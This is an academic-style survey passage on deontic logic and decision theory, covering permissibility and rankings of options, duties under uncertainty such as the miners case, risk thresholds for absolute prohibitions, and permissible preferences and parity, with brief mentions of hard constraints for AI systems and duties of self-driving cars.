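Paul McNamara's solution, developed partly with Edwin Mares, separates the line between acceptable and unacceptable options from the ranking of the acceptable ones. The line determines what you must do, and the top of the ranking determines what you ought to do. The bottom of the ranking determines the least you can do, and any permissible option better than that goes beyond duty. A statement can then have any of twelve statuses instead of three, and adding praise and blame raises the number to 84.

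The conservation law provides such a line. If we rank the permissible plans by wildlife alone, A+ is the least the town can do, while C and B go beyond what the law requires. We need both the verdicts and the ranking to see this.

This is harder to handle with the preference-based definitions. If giving another $100 to the Red Cross is better than not giving it, Osherson and Weinstein's definition makes giving it obligatory, and the same may be true of the next $100. Hansson's principle, by contrast, allows a less generous act to be permissible alongside a more generous one.

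The philosopher Douglas Portmore has proposed using two rankings, one based on moral reasons and the other on all reasons, including the agent's own interests. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both:

| Act | Moral ranking | Ranking by all reasons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 3 | Forbidden |
| Give a little | 3 | 5 | Permissible |
| Give a lot | 10 | 4 | Permissible, beyond duty |

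This has the same structure as maximality with a set of two utility functions. Giving a lot is morally better than giving a little, but it is worse for the giver, so it isn't better overall and both are permissible.

### Rules that depend on the menu or the agent

Some duties conflict with the idea that the verdicts come from a fixed ranking of outcomes. Sen's best-known example is a polite dinner guest who would like an apple. Taking one is permissible if there are two in the bowl, but if only one is left, taking nothing is obligatory, because it would be impolite to take the last one.

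No single utility function over "nothing", "this apple" and "the other apple" can produce these verdicts, because the first requires "nothing" to score higher than "this apple" and the second requires "this apple" to score at least as high as "nothing". A set of utility functions doesn't help under maximality or E-admissibility, because an option that scores lower than another under every function is still ruled out when a third option is added. Minimax regret can depend on the menu in this way, but for reasons unrelated to good manners.

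The town could adopt a similar rule, such as "never build the plan that is worst for wildlife". With B and C on the menu, the rule forbids C. If the menu also includes A, the rule forbids A and permits C. Bare verdicts can record this, because each menu can have its own list of permissible plans.

Other duties depend on who acts. Sen also describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it himself. The seating is the same in both cases, so a utility function over seating plans can't explain the difference.

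Duties to keep one's own promises raise a similar problem for any ranking that all agents share. Suppose that Ann must keep her promise even if this leads Ben to break two of his, and that the same holds for Ben. Each must also break as few of their own promises as possible. Write (1, 0) for the outcome in which Ann breaks one promise and Ben breaks none. A shared ranking would need to satisfy

(0, 2) ≻ (1, 0) ≻ (2, 0) ≻ (0, 1) ≻ (0, 2).

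Ann's duties give the first two comparisons and Ben's give the other two. The four comparisons form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

### Redescribing the outcomes

The standard reply is that these outcomes leave out something that matters. James Dreier argued in 1993 that an act's consequences can include whatever is relevant to the act under a moral theory. The guest's options then become "taking the last apple", "taking nothing" and "taking an apple and leaving another". If their utilities are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, he takes nothing in the first case and an apple in the second. For promises, Dreier gives each agent a separate ranking. Ann's gives priority to her own promises and Ben's to his, so the cycle disappears. Portmore defends a broad version of this claim, on which every remotely plausible moral theory has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts by ranking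 outcomes.

The reply works for these cases, but the same method can fit any list of verdicts, however arbitrary, as long as every menu has a permissible option. If every outcome includes a description of the menu from which the agent chose it, each outcome belongs to only one menu. We can then give every permissible outcome a score of 1 and every forbidden one a score of 0, and the best outcomes in each menu will be exactly the permissible ones. We therefore can't use the resulting utility function to predict the verdicts for a new menu.

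A rule for when to redescribe outcomes would restore some content. John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, taking the last apple differs from taking one of two because manners make it reasonable to care about the difference. But someone has to judge what it is reasonable to care about before constructing the utility function, so that judgment can't come from the function.

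Campbell Brown also set limits to redescription in *Consequentialize This* (2011). He took consequentialism to be the view that one must always bring about the best available outcome, and argued that a consequentialist theory must give all agents the same ranking, rule out moral dilemmas, and give verdicts that fit together in a way he called dominance. A theory that violates any of these conditions cannot be turned into consequentialism. Dreier's separate rankings for Ann and Ben therefore don't count as consequentialist, although one may reply that this only shows how narrowly Brown defines the term. The condition about dilemmas is harder to avoid. When both the conservation law and the promise apply, the town does wrong whatever it does, but every ranking of a finite menu has at least one option that no other option beats.

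Redescription also leaves open whether the value or the duty comes first. If the guest took nothing because an empty fruit bowl was a bad outcome, he would also have a reason to stop other guests from taking the last apple, and he doesn't. His ranking can be limited to whether he takes the apple himself, but then it seems to record a rule he already follows rather than explain it. The ranking can still represent his preferences, since an ordinary utility function also records preferences without explaining them. The lack of explanation matters if the ranking is supposed to show why he should follow the rule.

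The conservation law is easy to redescribe as a value. One method is a priority list, which *A logic for instrumental obligation* (Yan and He, 2025) uses to rank possible situations. In the paper's example, John can lose weight through sport or pills, but the pills have side effects. Avoiding side effects ranks above losing weight, so he ought to choose sport. The town could put "wildlife scores at least 2.2" at the top of its list and compare two plans by utility only when both meet this condition or both fail it.

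A numerical penalty would do the same. If both goods are scored from 0 to 10 and w is at most 0.7, a plan that breaks the law can't score 7 or more points higher than one that follows it. Subtracting 7 points from every illegal plan's score therefore puts them all below every legal plan. But the scores would still rank the legal plans, though the law doesn't. A penalty of 700 points would produce the same ranking as a penalty of 7, and the rankings could differ only if it was uncertain whether a plan would break the law.

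## Duties when outcomes are uncertain

Ten miners are in one of two shafts, east or west, and a flood is coming. You think they are equally likely to be in either, and you have only enough sandbags to block one. If you block the right one, all ten live. If you block the wrong one, all the water reaches the miners and they all die. If you leave both open, the water divides and nine live. Donald Regan devised this case in 1980, and Derek Parfit later made it well known among philosophers.

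| Act | Saved if they are in the east shaft | Saved if they are in the west shaft | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block east | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block west | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that you ought to block neither shaft, but under the best-worlds semantics, blocking a shaft is obligatory. The best worlds are those where all ten miners live, and in every one of them you block the shaft the miners are in.

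Conditional obligation doesn't help. Given that the miners are in the east shaft, you ought to block that shaft, and so you ought to block one of the two. The same conclusion follows given that they are in the west shaft. In the semantics of Hansson and Lewis, whatever is obligatory under each of two conditions that cover every case is obligatory outright, so you still ought to block one. The semantics goes wrong here because it compares worlds you can't choose between, since you can't choose to block whichever shaft the miners are in without knowing where they are.

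Choosing the action with the highest expected number of miners saved gives the right answer, even if the two shafts aren't equally likely. Blocking neither is best as long as the chance that the miners are in the east shaft is between 10% and 90%. Maximin gives the same answer, because blocking neither saves nine miners even in the worst case. The two rules would give different answers if leaving both shafts open saved only four miners. With equally likely shafts, blocking one would save five miners on average, so the expected number would favour blocking a shaft, while maximin would still favour blocking neither.

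### "Ought" as higher expected value

Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Daniel Lassiter have each proposed that "ought" depends on expected value. In Jackson's example from 1991, a doctor can prescribe a drug that will partly cure a skin complaint. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the partial cure, though she knows one of the other drugs would be better.

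Goble extends the idea from acts to statements. Roughly, p ought to be the case if p has a higher expected value than not-p. A statement's expected value is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Lassiter treats "ought" as a matter of degree, a little like "tall", so p's expected value has to be high enough compared with the alternatives. Osherson and Weinstein also compare p with not-p, but they use only the nearest situation where each is true instead of averaging over all such situations.

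Using expected values blocks the inference from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it". Suppose mailing the letter is worth 5, burning it −1 and leaving it on the desk 0. If you would burn it nine times out of ten when you do one or the other, "you mail it or burn it" has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4. That is worse than leaving it on the desk, so you aren't obliged to mail it or burn it.

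Besides the deontic operators and a ranking of worlds, these accounts need probabilities for the facts and utilities whose differences are meaningful. The order "ten saved, some saved, none saved" is the same whether the middle result saves nine or four, but the duty is different. A town that hasn't settled its weight w can apply such an account only for one value of w at a time.

They also need probabilities for the agent's own acts, which is harder to accept. Suppose a professor is the best person to review a book, but would probably never finish the review if he took the job. Accepting the job has a low expected value, so he ought to decline, and his laziness releases him from the duty. Jackson and Robert Pargetter endorsed this conclusion in 1986. Others find it too lenient, since he could take the job and write the review.

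### Orders of magnitude

People give advice without knowing exact probabilities or utilities. Judea Pearl, in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, interprets "you ought to do A if C" as a claim that, given C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. Because the difference has to be large, he needs only the orders of magnitude of the probabilities and utilities.

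Let ε be a very small number. A world with a surprise rank of k has a probability of roughly ε^k, so rank 0 means a serious possibility and higher ranks mean greater surprise. An outcome with a utility rank of i is worth roughly 1/ε^i if it is good, or minus that amount if it is bad. Multiplying the two gives

ε^k × 1/ε^i = 1/ε^(i − k).

Each unit of surprise therefore cancels one unit of importance. A disaster of rank 2 counts as rank 1 if it would be mildly surprising (k = 1), and stops mattering if it would be very surprising (k = 2).

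Pearl's example is the advice to take an umbrella if it is cloudy. Being caught in the rain without one has a rank of −1, and everything else has a rank of 0. When it is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility. Leaving the umbrella to chance then has a rank of −1 and taking it has a rank of 0, so you ought to take it. On a clear day, rain would be surprising by one unit, which cancels the harm, so the duty no longer applies.

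The theory also needs a causal network, a diagram of which facts influence which. Seeing that the ground is wet is evidence of rain, but wetting it with a hose isn't. Pearl illustrates the difference with a robot that complains of the dark. A second robot tells it to push the light switch up, then, on hearing that the switch is already up, tells it to push the switch down. Both pieces of advice are correct, because darkness alone suggests a normal switch in the down position, but darkness with the switch up means that the switch is reversed. To reach the second piece of advice, the theory must also assume that pushing the switch won't change its type.

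Without information about what the agent can control, the theory gives useless advice. Pearl admits that, under the theory, you ought to stop the rain if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella.

In the miners case, suppose a result in which some miners live has rank 0 and one in which none live has rank −1. Blocking either shaft carries a serious possibility of the worse result, so you ought to block neither, assuming that you might otherwise have blocked one. The advice would be the same if blocking neither saved only four miners instead of nine, because both results have rank 0. When an act might lead to either enormous success or terrible disaster, order-of-magnitude reasoning leaves its rank ambiguous. Pearl chooses to be cautious and gives it the lower rank, but he allows that other attitudes are legitimate.

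### Duties that depend on belief

Another approach adds beliefs to a logic of action. In stit logic ("stit" is short for "sees to it that"), time branches into possible histories, and an act rules out some of them. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history that her act leaves open. John Horty used this logic to define what an agent ought to do as whatever all her optimal acts guarantee.

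Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, apply three versions of this definition to an example based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him if he has eaten recently. He ate an hour ago, but his chart is wrong about this. The doctor gives him the anaesthetic and he dies. In their model, giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, and withholding it is worth 0. The doctor believes there is a 90% chance that his stomach is empty.

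- Her objective duty depends on the facts. Since he has eaten, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic.
- Her subjective duty depends on what she knows. She can't rule out either possibility, and neither act is at least as good as the other in both, so she has no duty to do either.
- Her belief-based duty depends on expected utility. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she ought to give it.

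The last duty helps to excuse her, even though she caused the death. In the miners case, the objective duty is to block the right shaft, there is no subjective duty to take any of the three options, and the belief-based duty is to block neither shaft. An agent always knows when she has a belief-based duty and could knowingly fulfil it, so it can guide her in cases where an objective duty can't.

The definition has a flaw, because it weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variant in which giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 if it is full. Giving it is at least as good either way, yet they find that under some beliefs, by this definition, she ought to withhold it. For instance, she might think the stomach has a 20% chance of being empty if she gives the anaesthetic and a 90%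 chance if she doesn't, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 is less than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But what she does now can't change what the patient ate earlier. A causal network like Pearl's would prevent the mistake.

### A small chance of breaking an absolute rule

Some duties seem to be absolute prohibitions, which forbid an act however much good it would do. When outcomes are certain, any sufficiently large penalty can represent such a prohibition, so it made no difference whether the town subtracted 7 points or 700 from plans that break its conservation law. The size of the penalty matters once the town is unsure which plans will break the law.

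Suppose that the wildlife surveys may contain errors. Plan A is certain to fall below the legal minimum, A+ has a 4% chance of doing so, and C has a 0.1% chance. To leave aside the unsettled weight, let w be 0.5, so that the plans are worth 5, 5.5 and 4.8 before any penalty. The town could treat the prohibition in several ways:

| Treatment | A | A+ | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | None |
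| Lexical priority (lowest chance first) | 100% | 4% | 0.1% | C |
| Threshold of 5% | Forbidden | 5.5 | 4.8 | A+ |
| Finite cost of 7 | −2 | 5.22 | 4.79 | A+ |
| Finite cost of 700 | −695 | −22.5 | 4.1 | C |

If breaking the law has infinite disvalue, a tiny risk of breaking it is as bad as breaking it for certain. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that if fulfilling a duty also has infinite positive value, every option's expected value would be ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, because every option plausibly has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one.

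Lexical priority compares plans by their chance of violation and uses utility only to break ties. It distinguishes A+ from A, but it would still rank C first if C's chance of violation were 3.99%, or if C had zero utility. Exact ties are rare, so utility would seldom affect the choice.

A threshold lets the town ignore small risks. In *Another thought on consequentializing*, Pruss (2022) finds it very implausible that one should refuse to save many lives because of a 1% chance of violating a constraint. He tentatively explains this by suggesting that such constraints forbid setting one's will against a basic good, such as an innocent life, and that someone who runs a small risk isn't doing this. This explanation gives a reason to treat small risks differently from near-certain violations, but not a way to set the threshold.

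If the penalty for a violation is finite, the expected penalty grows smoothly with the risk. A+ beats C if the penalty is below about 18 points. A penalty between 7 and 18 points therefore makes the law absolute when outcomes are certain, while still letting the town accept a 4% risk. This works only because no park can score more than 10 on either good. If the benefits were lives saved, with no upper limit, enough of them would outweigh any finite penalty.

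### Two permissible risks that add up

Jackson and Smith raised a problem for thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You ought to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but you must never kill an innocent one, and you can't be sure that either skier knows what he is doing.

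Say that the threshold is 5%, and that each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You ought to shoot each of them, because 4% is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or 7.84%, so you must not shoot both. This violates the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. With 17 skiers, it would be more likely than not that you had killed an innocent person. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because two independent risks that are each just below it will together exceed it.

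Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, not groups. Each skier has a claim that you not shoot him unless you are sure enough of his guilt. You are sure enough about each, so shooting both wrongs neither. The drawback is that the chance of killing someone innocent no longer matters in itself. The reply also doesn't extend to rules like the conservation law, which don't protect particular people.

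Tarsney gives a different reply, which starts by asking where a threshold could come from. Suppose that you have a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has infinite positive value and breaking one has infinite negative value. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. With a 50% chance that you promised, the chances of doing at least this well are:

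| Act | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, so Stochastic Dominance, the principle that favoured the improved lottery in Hare's coin toss, requires you to paint. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth 20 and painting has only a 49% chance of being worth at least that much, so the principle no longer applies. The 50% threshold therefore follows from the principle. It falls to 40% if your team has a one in three chance of losing and a loss would make the game worth −10.

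This threshold is so lenient that a judge could convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that Stochastic Dominance is only a minimum requirement, and that other principles may require more caution. But he concedes that making the threshold depend on how serious the violation is would bring the theory closer to weighing expected losses.

For the skiers, he proposes judging only single choices by their risks. Shooting both is then permissible because each shot is permissible, even if a crack shot could kill both skiers with one bullet, since she would still be settling two separate questions. But suppose that she can only shoot both or neither. She then has a single choice with a 7.84% risk, which is forbidden. Whether she may fire the same bullet at the same two people depends on whether she could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely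 counterintuitive, but he thinks that every absolutist must accept something of the kind. His argument is a chain of small steps:

1. An agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. So a thousand agents may each run such a risk, with different potential victims and different people to save. (The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%.)
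3. So one agent may run all thousand risks over her lifetime.
4. So she may run them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button that does the same.
5. So she may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons.
6. So she may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. So she may press it even if she knows who the ten are.

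She may therefore kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so the prohibition isn't absolute. Tarsney thinks step 5 is the least implausible one to reject, as his treatment of the skiers implies. The individualist reply blocks the argument only at step 7, because each potential victim has just a 1% chance of being innocent until the agent has the names, when ten of them are certain to be innocent. Tarsney objects that, on this view, she may kill innocent people only if she takes care not to learn who they are.

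### Giving up thresholds

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the problem lies in judging an act by its own risk alone. He proves that a theory must use a fixed limit of some kind if it judges acts this way, forbids some uncertain violations and permits some risky acts. Such a theory will judge a series of acts differently depending on whether they are described separately or together. It also gives no reason to prefer the safest option when every option is over the limit. For example, a 5% limit forbids both a plan with a 6% chance of breaking the law and the only alternative, which has a 90% chance.

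He considers two theories that avoid these results. The first, lexical priority, selects the 6% plan, but if leaving the skiers alone violates no duty, it forbids shooting them however small the chance that they are innocent. In the second, the value of doing good approaches a limit below the value of respecting the constraint. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, also argue that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate absolutism, such as the view that saving one life matters more than sparing any number of people a mild headache. Suppose that saving a life is worth 100, and that the value of preventing headaches approaches 50 as their number grows. Saving a life for certain is then always better than preventing headaches, but a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 1, which is less than the value of preventing enough headaches.

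With a limit of this kind, the millionth headache counts for almost nothing, though it hurts as much as any other. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that this is hard to avoid. Given modest assumptions, if some amount of one good is better than any amount of another, we can't compare two outcomes while ignoring the people the choice doesn't affect. Lee-Stronach accepts that moral value doesn't simply add up. On his view, the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong while doing it, so making a society happy by torturing a child has little or no moral value. He finds the same idea in Kant, who held that nothing else is good without a good will.

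The limit doesn't fully solve the skier problem either. If it applies separately to each choice, a thousand rescues can each justify a small risk, but a single act that combines them can't justify the combined risk. If it applies to all the good an agent ever does, later rescues count for less, so an agent who has already saved many people may have to let the next ten die.

Seth Lazar has also defended finite values, without requiring the prohibition to be absolute. Risks and benefits then add up in the same way. If killing an innocent person is as bad as losing K lives, shooting one skier is right when 0.04K is less than 10, and shooting both is right when 0.08K is less than 20, which is the same condition. But any K low enough to permit the first step of Tarsney's chain also permits the last. A 1% risk of killing an innocent person is justified to save ten people only if K is below 1,000,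 and killing ten people to save 10,000 is then justified too. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what distinguished deontology from weighing consequences.

### Maximising under a cap

A threshold leaves open which of the permitted acts to choose. One can complete it by maximising expected utility among the acts that pass:

choose the act with the highest expected utility, provided that its chance of violation is at most 5%.

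Barrington's version, Filtered Maximization, discards acts whose expected "duty value" is too low and then selects the remaining act with the highest expected value. Because the filter uses an expected value, a small chance of a grave violation can count as much as a larger chance of a minor one. A cap on the probability of a violation does not account for how grave the violation would be.

In the park example, the capped rule selects A+. If every plan exceeded the cap, the rule would select none, so it needs a fallback, such as picking the plan with the lowest chance of violation.

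If the town can choose by lottery, the capped rule also has the odd consequence that the town should take a small chance of knowingly breaking the law. The stadium plan is certain to break the law, but it scores 10 for recreation and 2.1 for wildlife, so it is worth 6.05 at w = 0.5. If the town built the stadium with a probability of about 1.04% and chose A+ otherwise, the overall chance of violation would be exactly 5%, and the expected utility would rise from 5.5 to about 5.506. Yet if the lottery selected the stadium, applying the cap again would forbid building it. As with the skiers, one has to decide whether the limit applies to each act or to the whole plan.

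An agent may have reason to follow strict limits even if morality has no absolute prohibitions. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems with constraints that no amount of expected value can override. A system that attempts mass murder might be right that this would produce the most value, but its goals are far more likely to be badly wrong. Suppose that one system in a thousand would attempt it because of bad goals, and one in a million because it was right. About 999 of every 1,000 attempts would then come from bad goals. The argument supports limiting how the system can act on its calculations, rather than adding a penalty to them, because the penalty could also be wrong.

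Engineers have also used stit logic to state the duties of self-driving cars. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) apply Horty's version to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel proposed, meant to prevent accidents if every car follows them. They translate some of the rules into the logic, derive undesirable consequences from them, and give an algorithm that checks whether a system has a particular obligation. In this logic, each possible history has a value, and one act beats another if it is better whatever the other drivers do. The car ought to bring about any result that all its unbeaten acts guarantee.

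In one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples, a car can stay behind a slower one or overtake it in the oncoming lane. They give every history in which the car stays a higher value than every history in which it overtakes, because staying removes the risk of a head-on collision. The car therefore ought to stay, and if it overtakes anyway, it ought to return to its lane. The definition of an optimal act uses no probabilities, so the values have to reflect the risk. Overtaking on an empty road counts as worse than staying, even though nothing goes wrong. If the values reflected only what happened, overtaking safely could be better than staying, neither act would rank above the other, and the car would have no duty to stay. A rule that allowed overtaking only when a collision was unlikely enough would need probabilities, as in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic, and a limit on the chance of a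 collision.

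## Permissible preferences: deontic terms applied to rankings

Preferences themselves can also be obligatory, permissible or forbidden. In 1889 the philosopher Franz Brentano wrote that to call one good better than another is to say that preferring it is correct. Later philosophers, including A. C. Ewing and T. M. Scanlon, developed the idea that a thing's value consists in the attitudes that people ought to have towards it. They used only the strong deontic term, "ought". In 2004 Joshua Gert added the weaker one, "may", which makes room for parity. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, gives the resulting definitions, for someone familiar with both items:

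- x is better than y when preferring x is required.
- x and y are equally good when indifference is required.
- x and y are on a par when preferring x is permissible and preferring y is permissible too.
- x and y are incomparable when neither preference is permissible and nor is indifference, so that one must leave them unranked.

### Ranges of permissible strength

Gert assumed that preferences for single items have measurable strengths, and gave each item a range of permissible strengths. If x has the range 10 to 40 and y has 5 to 30, a person may prefer both with strength 20, which makes her indifferent. She may also prefer x with strength 30 and y with strength 10, or the reverse, so x and y are on a par. According to his Range Rule, x is better than y exactly when the weakest permissible preference for x is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for y.

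This is the range rule discussed earlier, so it cannot represent two unranked options that both have improved versions. Rabinowicz traces this failure to Gert's assumption that any permissible strength for one item may be combined with any permissible strength for another. In the park example, if reason permits every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, a person could give A a strength of 6 and A+ a strength of 5, and so prefer A, the worse plan.

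Equality and incomparability are also problems for Gert's account. Two different items can be equally good only if both have the same single permissible strength, which Gert would expect to be rare. Two items can be incomparable only if one of them has no permissible strengths at all, but that item would be incomparable with everything.

### Chang's proof

Chang asks whether another rule for comparing ranges could do better. She reads the ranges as values, without Gert's account of preference strength, and begins with two short arguments against the Range Rule.

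The first objection is that every item is as good as itself, so identical ranges must represent equality, whereas Gert counts them as parity. Rabinowicz replies that a person has only one strength of preference for an item at a time, so she can't prefer it to itself. But Chang also applies the argument to an item and its exact twin, and Gert's model does allow someone to prefer one twin to the other.

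The second argument is about improvements. Under the Range Rule, an improved item's range must lie wholly above its old range. So if x's range reaches at least as high as y's, any improvement to x makes it better than y.

Chang's appendix considers every rule that depends only on how the ends of two ranges are placed. She assumes that:

- a range wholly above another represents a better item, and only identical ranges represent equally good ones;
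- turning the ranges upside down turns "better" into "worse";
- betterness is transitive, parity is symmetric, and no two of the four relations hold at once;
- if two items are on a par, either can improve without becoming better than the other.

The proof has three steps.

1. An item can't be worse if both ends of its range are at least as high. Suppose that x were worse than y whenever x's range sat on top of y's and touched it. Stack three ranges, 2 to 3, 1 to 2 and 0 to 1. The top item would be worse than the middle one and the middle one worse than the bottom one, so the top item would be worse than the bottom one, although its range lies wholly above. Similar arguments cover the other positions and leave 46 possible rules.
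2. When one range lies strictly inside the other, the items must be on a par. Upside down, the inner range is still inside, so an item that was better in this position would also be worse. Turning the ranges over also swaps a shared top for a shared bottom, so these two positions need the same verdict. Transitivity supplies further links. If a shared end allows betterness, then 2 to 4 beats 2 to 3, which beats 1 to 3, so overlapping ranges allow it too. Only four rules remain.
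3. Three of the four count two items as on a par when their ranges share one end, as 1 to 3 and 1 to 2 do. Under each of these rules, any improvement to the first item also makes it better than the second, which the last assumption forbids.

| Position of x's range | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly above y's | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Above y's, touching it | Better | Better | Better | On a par |
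| Overlapping, both ends higher | Better | Better | On a par | On a par |
| One end shared, the other higher | Better | On a par | On a par | On a par |
| One range strictly inside the other | On a par | On a par | On a par | On a par |
| Identical | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |

The survivor is rule 1, which Chang calls the Pareto Interval Rule. Denœux and Shenoy compare bets in the same way.

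She then rejects this rule as well. Under it, any three items on a par have nested ranges. Anything better than both the item with the widest range and the item with the narrowest must have a range that reaches at least as high as the widest and starts at least as high as the narrowest, so it is also better than the third item. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two might be better than both its ingredients but not better than the third juice. The rule excludes this, because a mixture of the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges would have to be better than the third.

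Rabinowicz uses the same six-item structure to reject a slightly stricter version of the rule. Ranges compared by both ends can represent an order only if it consists of exactly the comparisons that come out the same way in two complete rankings. The six-item order needs three rankings. The park plans need only two, which is why artificial ranges could fit them earlier.

### Whole orderings instead of ranges

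Since the trouble comes from combining strengths freely, Rabinowicz specifies the permissible combinations directly. He replaces the ranges with a class of whole preference orderings, each rationally permissible. Each ordering must be transitive but may leave some pairs of items unranked. One item is better than another if it is higher in every ordering in the class. Two items are equally good if every ordering ranks them equally, and on a par if some orderings rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. They are incomparable if every ordering leaves them unranked.

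For the park, two orderings are enough. At w = 0.3 the order is B+, B, C, A+, A, and at w = 0.7 it is A+, A, C, B+, B. In both orderings, A+ ranks above A and B+ ranks above B. Every other pair reverses order, so the two plans in each of those pairs are on a par.

A person can have four attitudes to a pair: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, or leaving the two unranked. At least one of them must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations:

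| Permissible rankings | Must rank them | May also leave them unranked |
|---|---|---|
| x above y | x is better | No usual name |
| x above y, or level | x is at least as good | No usual name |
| Level | Equally good | No usual name |
| y above x, or level | y is at least as good | No usual name |
| y above x | y is better | No usual name |
| Either above the other, but not level | Fully on a par | On a par |
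| Either above the other, or level | Fully on a par | On a par |
| None | (Excluded) | Incomparable |

"At least as good" usually means "better or equally good", but not in the second row. Plan D ties with A at w = 0.3 and beats it at every higher weight, so it is at least as good as A but neither better nor equally good.

Some of these relations may have no real examples. But there may be cases where it is permissible to prefer either of two items but not to be indifferent between them. David Braddon-Mitchell suggested one to Rabinowicz: it is permissible to prefer analytic to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but indifference seems irrational.

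Different classes of permissible orderings can produce the same full list of these pairwise relations. Rabinowicz compares a class containing the orderings xyz, xzy and zyx with another containing yxz, yzx and zxy. Every pair is on a par in both classes. But a rule that selects every item ranked first in at least one permissible ordering would select x and z from the first class, and y and z from the second.

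### What an agent leaves open and what reason allows

A class of permissible orderings works much like a set of utility functions, since both rank options by unanimity. They differ formally in two ways. Orderings don't record how much better one plan is than another, so orderings of the five plans alone can't determine whether a coin toss between A and B is better than C. A utility function, unlike a permissible ordering, can't leave two options unranked, so a set of utility functions can't represent incomparability as Rabinowicz defines it.

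The interpretation differs more. Suppose reason permits every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and one town has settled on w = 0.6. It prefers A to B, and a single utility function represents its preferences, but A and B are still on a par because it could reasonably have preferred B. A second town hasn't chosen a weight, so representing its preferences takes a set of functions. The permissible orderings are the same for both towns. The first town has no unranked options for a money pump to exploit, so an argument that agents should complete their preferences doesn't rule out items being on a par.

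A town can also have a preference that this standard forbids. At w = 0.9, it would rank a plan with 8.5 for recreation and 0.5 for wildlife above A, by 7.7 to 7.4, even though A is better at every permissible weight. The town could not detect this mistake from its own utility function alone.

Chang had earlier modelled parity with a set of utility functions, each representing a legitimate evaluation. Rabinowicz objects that if two items are on a par, neither is better, so an evaluation that ranks one as better is incorrect. Opposite preferences avoid this problem, provided that a preference isn't itself an evaluation. His account also differs from the view that "better" is vague. When the orderings disagree, he holds that it is definitely false that either item is better, while a defender of vagueness would say this is indeterminate.

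### Preferring without judging better

But perhaps a preference does involve an evaluation. Rabinowicz at first understood preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A on the balance of reasons. Someone who prefers A in this sense seems to think that the reasons for A are stronger. Yet if she knows that A and B are on a par, she must deny that A is better.

In a second paper titled *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) offers two answers. The first is that she may recognise that her weighting of the reasons is optional. The second redefines preferring x to y as favouring x more than y, where favouring is an attitude to one item at a time, such as liking or admiring, so she can admire Mozart more than Haydn without having compared them.

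The change also solves some other problems. It makes preference transitive by definition, because "greater than" is transitive, and it makes examples of incomparability easier to find. The admiration that Isaac Newton deserves is so unlike the admiration that Mother Teresa deserves that the two may have no common scale. It is harder to see why anyone should be required to have no disposition to choose between two options, except perhaps in a tragic case such as *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must choose which of her children to save.

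Another response is to make the permissions relative to a way of weighing the reasons. Preferring A might be permissible relative to one weighing and preferring B relative to another, though neither is permissible without qualification. This response relies on the difference between a sufficient reason for a preference and a decisive one. It keeps preference close to judgment, but it gives up Gert's simple idea that two well-informed people can disagree in their preferences without either being mistaken.

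Johan Gustafsson objects to Rabinowicz's account on the principle that every value relation should have a matching preference relation. The account includes parity as a value relation but has no corresponding attitude of holding two items on a par. Rossi (2015) replies in *Value and Preference Relations* that there is no independent reason to expect such a match. He argues that Gustafsson must either give up the principle or deny that several preferences between the same two items can be permissible.

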